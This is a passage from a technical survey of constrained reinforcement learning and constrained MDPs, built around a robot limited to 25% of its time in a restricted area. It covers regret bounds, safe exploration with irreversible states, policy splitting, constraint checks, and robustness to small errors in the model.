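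Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) compared the two approaches in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. The Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the limit by the end of training. CPO mostly did not, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations. The bound for each update assumes accurate estimates, so a designer has to measure the trained policy's cost rather than rely on the bound.

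### Weakly communicating models

In a weakly communicating model, an agent can stay in one part of the model indefinitely and learn nothing about the rest, so the algorithm has to make it explore. A wrong estimate also does more harm, because the agent may take a long time to get back from a bad state.

Chen and colleagues gave the first algorithms with proven guarantees for this class. The algorithms divide the run into episodes of H steps and, for each episode, solve a linear program that allows for uncertainty about the model. Regret and constraint violation are both of order T^(2/3). Adding conditions that limit the bias span lowers both to order √T, but the resulting problem is no longer convex, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

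For large models, researchers often assume that the transition probabilities are linear in a set of known features of each state and action. The amount the agent has to learn then depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. *Achieving Sub-linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP with Linear Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm whose regret and constraint violation over T steps both grow at most as T^(3/4). In May 2026, Yu and colleagues improved this rate to T^(2/3) with a primal-dual algorithm, using their strong duality theorem.

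The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off in choosing the episode length H. The algorithm plans each episode as if the run ended after H steps, which adds a roughly constant error per episode, or T/H in total. Longer episodes reduce this error, but the algorithm changes the multiplier only once per episode, and the resulting error, of order √(HT), grows with H. The two errors are equal when H = T^(1/3), and both are then T^(2/3).

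Posterior sampling also works for communicating models. In *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024) prove √T bounds on both regret and constraint violation, averaged over a distribution of possible models.

| Assumption | Model or policy | Regret | Violation | Efficient? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Table of states | √T | Constant | Yes | Chen and colleagues |
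| Ergodic | Table of states | √T, averaged over models | √T, averaged over models | Yes | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Ergodic | Table of states | T^(5/6), in expectation | Zero, in expectation, for very long runs | Yes | Wei and colleagues |
| Unichain | Policy with parameters | √T plus approximation error · T | √T plus approximation error · T | Yes | Satheesh and Aggarwal |
| Communicating | Table of states | √T, averaged over models | √T, averaged over models | Yes | Provodin and colleagues |
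| Weakly communicating | Table of states | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Yes | Chen and colleagues |
| Weakly communicating | Table of states | √T | √T | No | Chen and colleagues |
| Weakly communicating | Table of states | √T | √T | Yes | Yu and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Weakly communicating | Linear features | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | Yes | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Weakly communicating | Linear features | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Yes | Yu and colleagues, May 2026 |

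The entries omit logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the model, such as hitting times and bias spans. These constants can be very large, so a smaller exponent does not guarantee a better result in a run of realistic length.

### Storing the violation in the state

The algorithm that Yu and colleagues published in September 2026 reaches √T efficiently because it has no multiplier to update. It adds a number z to the state, which records the violation so far:

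new z = z + c(s, a) − b

With the 25% limit, each step in Restricted raises z by 0.75 and each step in Open lowers it by 0.25. The agent is charged for increases in z and refunded for decreases:

reshaped reward = r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(new z)

The function Φ is a Huber potential, a parabola that turns into a straight line with slope Λ once z reaches a width W:

- Φ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0
- Φ(z) = Λz² / (2W) for z between 0 and W
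- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) for z > W

Yu and colleagues set W = √T and Λ = 2/slack, with the slack from the Slater condition. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the robot's rewards have to be divided by 3, and the best multiplier for model A falls from 1.5 to 0.5. For a run of 10,000 steps and a slack of 0.25, W is 100 and Λ is 8. The slope of Φ is the price of a further unit of violation:

| Violation so far, z | Price of a further unit |
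|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 0.24 |
| 6.25 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 4 |
| 100 or more | 8 |

At z = 10, for example, a step in Restricted costs 0.62 and a step in Open earns a refund of 0.20. If the robot in model A knew the transition probabilities, it would gain by crossing when the price was below 0.5 and lose when the price was above 0.5. Its violation would therefore stay around 6.25, or 0.06% of a 10,000-step run.

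To learn these probabilities, the algorithm divides the run into √T episodes of √T steps. In each one, it does the following:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all visits so far to each state-action pair, whatever the value of z was at the time.
2. Plan backwards from the end of the episode for every combination of state and z, adding a bonus to actions that the agent has rarely tried.
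3. For each value of z, cap the estimated values so that no state looks much better than the worst one.
4. Follow the plan, updating z after every step, and carry z over to the next episode.

Adding z gives the agent nothing more to learn, because the costs are known and determine z exactly. It also avoids the errors from changing the multiplier, which kept the efficient bound at T^(2/3).

The proof uses the fact that the charges and refunds cancel. Over the whole run they add up to Φ(z) at the final z, so the total reshaped reward equals the total reward minus Φ(z). A standard analysis of learning without limits then gives

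Regret(T) + Φ(z) ≤ a quantity of order √T

Since Φ is never negative, this bounds the regret. To bound the violation, Yu and colleagues have to rule out a large Φ(z) offset by a large negative regret. By strong duality, exceeding the limit can earn at most λ\* extra reward per unit of violation, apart from an error of order √T. The slope Λ is at least twice λ\*, so a violation much larger than √T would make the left side exceed its bound.

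The straight section keeps every penalty below Λ per unit. With the parabola alone, the slope would grow without limit, and a single step could incur a huge penalty.

"Efficient" means that the running time is polynomial, but it still grows quickly, in proportion to S² · A · T^(5/2) for S states, A actions and T steps. A run of a million steps with two states and two actions takes about 8 · 10¹⁵ operations, and the planner has to handle up to four billion values of z.

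Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small chain of states where the most rewarding policy breaks the limit. In ten runs of 32,000 steps, its regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps, T. Chen and colleagues' T^(2/3) algorithm earned more than the best policy within the limit, but only because its violation grew in proportion to T. This is consistent with its guarantee, which allows large constants, but it shows that the exponent may be of little use for predicting performance in a run of this length.

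All these results for weakly communicating models assume that an optimal stationary policy exists, but none exists in model B with the 25% limit. Chen and colleagues present the assumption as a known fact, citing a theorem in Puterman's 1994 textbook.

The problem matters because the bound contains the square of the optimal policy's bias span. In model B, the policy with crossing frequency d comes within d of the best reward, and its bias span for the cost is 3/(16d), which is about 19 for d = 0.01 and 188 for d = 0.001. Comparing the learner with a policy ten times closer to the optimum therefore makes the squared span a hundred times larger.

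### Why irreversible models resist learning

The table has no row for models such as model C. Chen and colleagues, citing Bartlett and Tewari (2009), note that learning requires a weakly communicating model even without limits, and the robot's situation shows why.

Suppose the robot starts in Open and does not know whether it is in model A or model C. As long as it stays in Open, it sees the same things in both. If it never crosses and the model is A, it loses 0.375 of reward per step, the difference between 1 and 1.375. If it crosses and the model is C, it can never leave, and its violation grows by 0.75 per step. Choosing at random does not help, because low regret in model A requires the robot to cross with probability close to 1, and it would then do the same in model C. Therefore, no algorithm can keep both regret low in model A and violation low in model C.

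Bonuses for rarely tried actions make this problem worse, because they lead an optimistic algorithm to favour "cross" when the robot has never tried it. The robot loses little by crossing once in model A, but in model C the first crossing determines what happens for the rest of the run.

Simulated training usually hides this problem. A Safety Gym episode ends after 1,000 steps and the robot starts again, so a one-way door can trap it for at most one episode. A robot that trains in a building has no such reset unless someone carries it back.

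Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, restrict exploration to states from which the agent can return. They point out that most exploration methods assume every state stays reachable, whereas many physical systems would break before exploring much. Their agent has a belief, a probability distribution over possible models. A policy counts as safe if, under this belief, the agent can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. The agent picks a safe policy that explores as much as possible.

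Finding the best safe policy is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Every policy that meets it is safe, but it also excludes some safe policies. In simulations that included a rover on Martian terrain, their method explored better than standard methods, which can leave the agent stuck.

The result depends on the initial belief. Suppose the robot gives model A a probability of 90% and model C a probability of 10%. If the required probability of return is 95%, the robot never crosses. Its belief never changes, because it learns nothing about the Restricted area by staying in Open, and if model A is correct, it never collects the extra reward. Information about the Restricted area would have to come from another source, such as a floor plan, a camera or another robot's experience. If the requirement is 80%, the robot may cross, with a 10% chance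 of being stuck for ever.

Designers who know the transitions that matter for safety can use a shield, which blocks dangerous actions while the agent learns everything else. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 shielding method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, designed for limits on the probability of reaching unsafe states. When the safety dynamics are known, the method guarantees safety and still allows the agent to earn the best reward possible within the limit.

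Being able to return does not by itself keep the robot within its 25% limit. But if the agent takes only actions it can certainly undo, the states it can reach form a communicating model, and the algorithms for communicating models can then handle the limit. In model C, this restriction leaves only "stay", which earns 1 per step.

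## Running the policy and checking that it meets the limit

A linear program gives the planner shares of time, and there is usually more than one way to make the robot produce them. In model A, the best plan is to stay in Open on 5/8 of all steps, cross on 1/8 and try to leave Restricted on 1/4. The robot could do this in at least three ways:

- **Randomise.** At every step in Open, cross with probability 1/6.
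- **Count.** Stay in Open five times, cross on the sixth step, and start the count again after each crossing.
- **Draw once.** At the start, pick "always cross" with probability 3/8 or "never cross" with probability 5/8, and keep to it for ever.

All three methods have an expected Restricted share of 25% and earn 1.375 per step. With the counter, for example, each round trip takes six steps in Open and an average of two in Restricted, or two steps in eight. But under the third method, the robot spends two thirds of its time in Restricted in 3/8 of runs and never goes there in the others, so no single run has a share of 25%.

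| Method | What the robot remembers | Long-run share in a single run | Standard deviation of the share after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise | Nothing | 25% | 1.9 percentage points |
| Count | A number from 0 to 5 | 25% | 1.2 points |
| Draw once | The policy drawn | 0% or 66.7% | 32 points |

The standard deviation measures how far a typical run is from the average over runs. The counter reduces it by fixing the time in Open, so only the time the robot takes to leave Restricted is still random.

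Ross proved in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that a "round-robin" policy, like the counter, is optimal for a unichain model with one limit. He conjectured the same for a "steering" policy, which depends on the whole history but needs barely more storage than a deterministic policy. For example, the robot could cross whenever its share of time in Restricted so far is below 25%, and otherwise stay. This rule corrects every excess, and after 1,000 steps the share is usually within 0.3 percentage points of the limit. Its drawback is that it also compensates for time spent below the limit. If a locked door kept the robot in Open for 10,000 steps, the robot would then cross at every chance for about 6,000 steps.

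A restart that erases the robot's memory does not affect the randomising robot. It resets the counting robot's count to zero, which can only delay the next crossing. A robot that draws a new policy after each restart would get close to 25% over many long periods in every run of model A, but in model C it would end up trapped in Restricted, as a robot that keeps replanning does.

### Avoiding randomisation

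A designer may not want a robot to act at random, because random behaviour is harder to predict and to reproduce after an accident. For finite unichain models with several limits, *Adaptive Computation of Optimal Nonrandomized Policies in Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Feinberg, 2009) gives a procedure for computing optimal policies that never randomise but change with time, as well as optimal mixtures of deterministic policies.

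Requiring a policy that neither randomises nor changes with time has greater drawbacks. In model A, it leaves only "never cross", which earns 1 instead of 1.375. In larger models, finding the best such policy is also hard. Velasquez proved this for long-run shares using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which Feinberg had already connected to discounted limits in *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000).

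A small example shows why the two are related. Suppose an agent moves along the arrows of a network with n points, and every move succeeds. Under a deterministic policy, it either returns to its starting point every k steps, for some k up to n, or never returns. Its discounted number of visits to the start is 1/(1 − γᵏ) if it returns and 1 if it doesn't. If the designer requires exactly 1/(1 − γⁿ), a deterministic policy must take the agent through all n points before it returns. With four points and γ = 0.9, a loop of four gives the required 2.91, a loop of three gives 3.69 and a loop of two gives 5.26. A randomised policy can also reach 2.91 by mixing different routes, so solving a linear program that allows randomisation does not show whether a loop through all four points exists.

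Feinberg's paper also shows that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard for "weighted" discounted problems, which combine several discount factors.

### Splitting a randomised policy

The weight of 3/8 in the third method follows from a general formula. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (2008), study how to split a randomised policy, that is, how to write its occupation measure as a weighted average of those of simpler policies. If the policy randomises in state s, the weight for action a is

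x(s, a) / xₐ(s)

where xₐ(s) is the share of time spent in s by an agent that always takes action a there and otherwise follows the original policy. In model A, the weight for crossing is (1/8) / (1/3) = 3/8, because a robot that always crosses is in Open a third of the time. The weight for staying is (5/8) / 1 = 5/8.

Denardo and colleagues prove the formula for discounted problems. In the talk *Splitting Randomized Stationary Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, Feinberg (2009) also discussed unichain models with average rewards, the case that applies here.

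If the policy randomises in several states, their algorithm splits it step by step:

1. Choose any deterministic policy that uses only actions from the original policy.
2. Give it the largest weight that does not exceed the planned share of any of its actions in the states that still randomise.
3. Subtract the shares that this policy accounts for. At least one action is now used up, so replace it with another that still has some of its share left.
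4. Repeat until the whole plan is accounted for.

With m limits, the planner needs at most m + 1 deterministic policies, and each differs from the next in only one state. (If several actions run out at once, the algorithm inserts zero-weight policies in between.) An inspector can therefore read the first policy in full and then only the changes. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012) gives an efficient version of the algorithm for models with finitely many states and actions.

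Splitting preserves the averages but not the probabilities of whole runs. Denardo and colleagues cite an example with only two deterministic policies, where no mixture of the two reproduces the run probabilities of a randomised policy. The same is true in Model A, where a robot that randomises at every visit will stay on some visits and cross on others, whereas a robot that draws a deterministic policy once makes the same choice at every visit.

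Splitting is therefore most useful when someone is responsible for many machines. The owner of eight robots can tell three to always cross and five to never cross, and the fleet's long-run share will be 25% without any random choice.

Splitting also helps when an agent acts in continuous time. Guo and Zhang point out in *Optimality of mixed policies for average continuous-time Markov decision processes with constraints* that a controller cannot make a fresh random choice at every instant, so it may be unclear how to carry out a randomised solution. They prove that, under certain stability conditions, a problem with N limits has an optimal mixture of at most N + 1 deterministic policies, and the controller draws one of them at the start. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) prove a similar bound for total costs in processes that eventually stop, in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes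 with an absorbing state*.

For discounted limits, the agent can also use a policy that stops randomising after a finite number of steps. Denardo and colleagues recall a 1996 theorem by Feinberg and Shwartz that some optimal policy has this form. The earlier gamble for model C at γ = 0.99 is an example, because its only random choice is at the first step. This does not work for the long-run limit in model A. Once the robot stops randomising, it either always crosses or never does, and its earlier steps don't affect the long-run average.

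### The check, step by step

Whatever method the designer chooses, the final check should use the policy that the robot will run, including its rounded probabilities and its default actions in states the robot should never visit. If the policy has memory, each state of the chain combines a state of the model with the contents of the memory. The counting robot in model A has seven such combinations, six for Open with counts from 0 to 5 and one for Restricted.

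For example, take model C with the Depot. The robot can leave Open for either Restricted or the Depot, and it can't return to Open from either. Suppose that at each step in Open the robot stays with probability 90%, goes to Restricted with probability 2% and goes to the Depot with probability 8%.

1. **Build the chain.** Average the transition probabilities over the actions the policy may take.
2. **Find the recurrent classes.** These are the strongly connected components with no arrow leading out. Here they are Restricted and the Depot.
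3. **Find the steady state of each class.** Solve the balance equations inside it, with the shares adding up to one. Here each class has one state, with a share of 100%.
4. **Find the probability of ending in each class.** Let h(s) be this probability from state s. It is 1 inside the class, 0 inside the other classes, and h(s) = Σ Pπ(s′ | s) · h(s′) in transient states. For Restricted, h(Open) = 0.9 · h(Open) + 0.02, so h(Open) = 0.2.
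5. **Combine.** Average these probabilities over the starting distribution β, multiply by the shares within each class and add up. The expected share of time in Restricted is 20%.
6. **Compare with the limit.**

The last step depends on the kind of limit. The robot meets a limit of 25% on the expected average. Under a sample-path constraint, every class that the robot can reach must meet the limit by itself, and Restricted, at 100%, does not. If the limit must hold in at least 95% of runs, the designer adds up the probabilities of the classes that fail. Here they total 20%, which is more than the 5% allowed.

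The three methods for model A also give different results under this check. The randomising and counting robots each have a single recurrent class with a Restricted share of 25%. The robot that draws once has two classes, one for each policy it may have drawn, with Restricted shares of 0% and 66.7%, so it meets the limit on average but exceeds it in the second class.

The check involves solving linear equations with at most one unknown per state of the chain, so it usually takes much less work than the planning. It works only for policies with finite memory, which excludes the steering policy because that policy keeps a running total that can grow without limit. The check also does not detect two kinds of failure.

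### Finite windows

The check concerns the limit of an infinitely long run. In model B, the near-optimal policy with crossing frequency d = 0.0001 passes because it spends exactly 25% of steps in Restricted in its only recurrent class. But its stays average 2,500 steps in Restricted and 7,500 in Open.

Suppose an inspector arrives at a random time, long after the start, and watches the robot for 1,000 steps. There is a 17% chance that the robot spends all of them in Restricted and a 66% chance that it spends none of them there. The inspector sees the robot both inside and outside Restricted in only about one inspection in six.

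The designer can work out how long the share takes to settle. If the robot moves from Open to Restricted with probability a per step and back with probability b, the variance of its share over n steps is about

(1/n) · ab / (a + b)² · (2 − a − b) / (a + b)

once n is much larger than the average length of a stay.

| Policy | Average stay in Restricted | Steps until the standard deviation is 1 percentage point | Reward per step |
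|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, crossing probability 1/6 | 2 steps | 3,750 | 1.375 |
| Model B, d = 0.01 | 25 steps | 68,000 | 1.49 |
| Model B, d = 0.001 | 250 steps | 700,000 | 1.499 |
| Model B, d = 0.0001 | 2,500 steps | 7 million | 1.4999 |

Reducing d from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds 0.0009 to the reward per step but makes the robot's share take ten times as long to settle. A designer should therefore choose d based on the length of time over which the limit matters, rather than make it as small as the solver allows.

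Even in model A, a policy exactly at the limit will exceed it in roughly half of all long windows. To keep the share over 1,000 steps below 25% in 95% of windows, the randomising robot needs a margin of about 1.6 standard deviations. The designer would plan for a long-run share of just under 22%, which would reduce the reward by about 0.05 per step.

For a precise answer, the designer can compute the whole distribution of the share by tracking the probability of each combination of current state and number of steps spent in Restricted so far. With two states and a window of 1,000 steps, this means updating about 2,000 probabilities 1,000 times, which is trivial for a computer.

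### Small errors in the model

The check also assumes that the transition probabilities are exact. In model C, a robot that never crosses has a Restricted share of 0%. But if "stay" has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of letting the robot slip through the door, the robot will eventually enter Restricted and never come back, so the true long-run share is 100%.

| Policy from Open | Share on paper | Share with one slip in a million steps |
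|---|---|---|
| Model A: never cross | 0% | 0.0002% |
| Model B: never cross, "leave" if in Restricted | 0% | 0.0002% |
| Model B: never cross, "remain" if in Restricted | 0% | 100% |
| Model C: never cross | 0% | 100% |

The two policies for model B differ only in a state that the robot should never visit. In the model, this difference has no effect on a robot that starts in Open, but it determines what happens after a slip.

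Mathematicians call a small change with such a large effect a singular perturbation. Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv, in *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, give a classic example by Schweitzer. A process has two states and switches between them with probability ε/2 per step. For any positive ε, however small, it spends half its time in each state in the long run. If ε is zero, it never leaves its starting state, so the number of recurrent classes changes from one to two and the long-run share of time in each state jumps from one half to either zero or one.

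More data makes the estimated probabilities more accurate but cannot prove that a probability is exactly zero. If the robot stays in Open for three million steps without slipping, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a slip is below one in a million per step.

A practical test is to add every physically conceivable transition with a tiny probability and run the check again. If the recurrent classes merge or disappear, the long-run figure depends on an assumption that nobody can confirm. A designer can sometimes remove this dependence by providing a way back. If someone returned the robot in model C to Open with probability 1% per step, it would spend only about 0.01% of the time in Restricted because of slips.

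Statements about a fixed period are much less sensitive to errors in the model. If, for every state and action, the modelled probability of any set of next states is off by at most ε, then the probability of any event within N steps is off by at most N · ε. A robot in model C that works for 10,000 steps and never chooses to cross therefore has at most a 1% chance of ending up in Restricted, although in the long run it spends 100% of its time there.

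### What perturbation theory offers

*Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems* (Altman and Gaitsgory, 1993) gives conditions under which the best value and policy change little when the costs, transition probabilities or discount factor change slightly. It covers average costs in models with a single recurrent class and discounted costs in general multichain models. Model C shows why discounting is more stable. At γ = 0.99, one slip in a million steps raises the discounted share from 0% to just 0.01%. The change is this small only because discounting gives almost no weight to the late steps, when the robot is likely to be in Restricted.

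In singular constrained problems, the value and the policy jump. A limit with no slack can cause such a jump even in a unichain model. If the robot in model A may spend no time in Restricted, "never cross" meets the limit when the robot cannot slip, but no policy meets it if there is any chance of slipping.

Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016), in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*, trace these jumps to the linear program. Its optimum can jump if a small change in the coefficients alters the number of independent equations, or if the program fails a form of the Slater condition, which requires a feasible solution with all unknowns above zero. Under further conditions, they construct a "limiting" linear program, whose solutions are the limits of the optimal solutions as the perturbation shrinks to zero.

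They use it to confirm Altman's conjecture that the programs for discounted and average rewards are connected in this way, with 1 − γ as the perturbation. The connection can be seen in the balance equations. If the planner writes each discounted share as x(s, a) + (1 − γ) · y(s, a) and collects terms, those without a factor of 1 − γ give the balance of the x variables, and those with exactly one factor of 1 − γ give the second condition of the multichain program.

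In model C, the discounted solutions approach the multichain solution, although the policies derived from them still end up in Restricted permanently. A limiting program therefore corrects the planned shares, but the designer still has to find a policy that produces them.

*Asymptotic linear programming and policy improvement for singularly perturbed Markov decision processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and Filar, 1999) gives a method for problems without limits. It computes a deterministic policy that is optimal for every sufficiently small perturbation, and it makes no assumption about recurrent classes. Suppose the designer of model B subtracts 3 for each step in Restricted, and consider two versions of "never cross", one in which the robot would leave Restricted and one in which it would remain there. Both earn 1 from Open. With any chance of slipping into Restricted, only the version that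 leaves still earns close to 1, so the method would select it. But the designer has to specify in advance which transitions may be slightly wrong.

### Planning for the worst model

A robust constrained MDP applies the limit to the worst model in a set the designer specifies. One common choice is a contamination set. With probability R at each step, an imaginary opponent chooses the next state; otherwise, the next state follows the model.

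In model A with R = 1%, the opponent would always choose Restricted. A robot that crosses with probability 1/6 would then have a share of 26.1%, just over the limit. If the robot lowers this probability to about 0.157, it stays within 25% in the worst case. When the model is correct, the robot then earns 1.358 instead of 1.375, a small loss for protection against errors of this size. In model C, the worst case is 100% for any R above zero, so no policy from Open meets the robust limit, and a robust planner would reveal the problem that the check on paper misses.

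Finding the best robust policy is harder than solving an ordinary CMDP. The worst model depends on the policy and may differ for the reward and each limit. The set of achievable worst-case occupation measures is not always convex, which is why strong duality can fail and several methods don't use Lagrange multipliers.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* adapts an earlier algorithm, CRPO, which improves the reward only while no constraint is violated. The new version measures violations under the worst model in the set. In tests on a grid world and a simulated car on a hill, it met its limits despite model errors, while CRPO could break them in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) treats the objective as one more limit. It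 sets a target for the objective, looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case violation, adjusts the target and repeats. This takes two nested loops, and the paper leaves open whether a faster single-loop algorithm can work.

Both methods use discounted totals, so in model C they would miss a slip whose effects appear only after a million steps. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* describes itself as the first treatment of the problem for long-run averages. Its algorithm reduces whichever is currently larger, the scaled objective or the worst violation of a limit. With slack in the limits, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. Without slack, the number grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many.

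But the guarantee assumes that every model in the set is ergodic. This excludes all three versions of the robot's building, including the one-way door, for which a robust limit would be most informative. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the assumption to weakly communicating models and bounds the error from a finite number of samples, but only for maximising a robust average reward without limits. An extension to limits would cover models A and B, but not model C.
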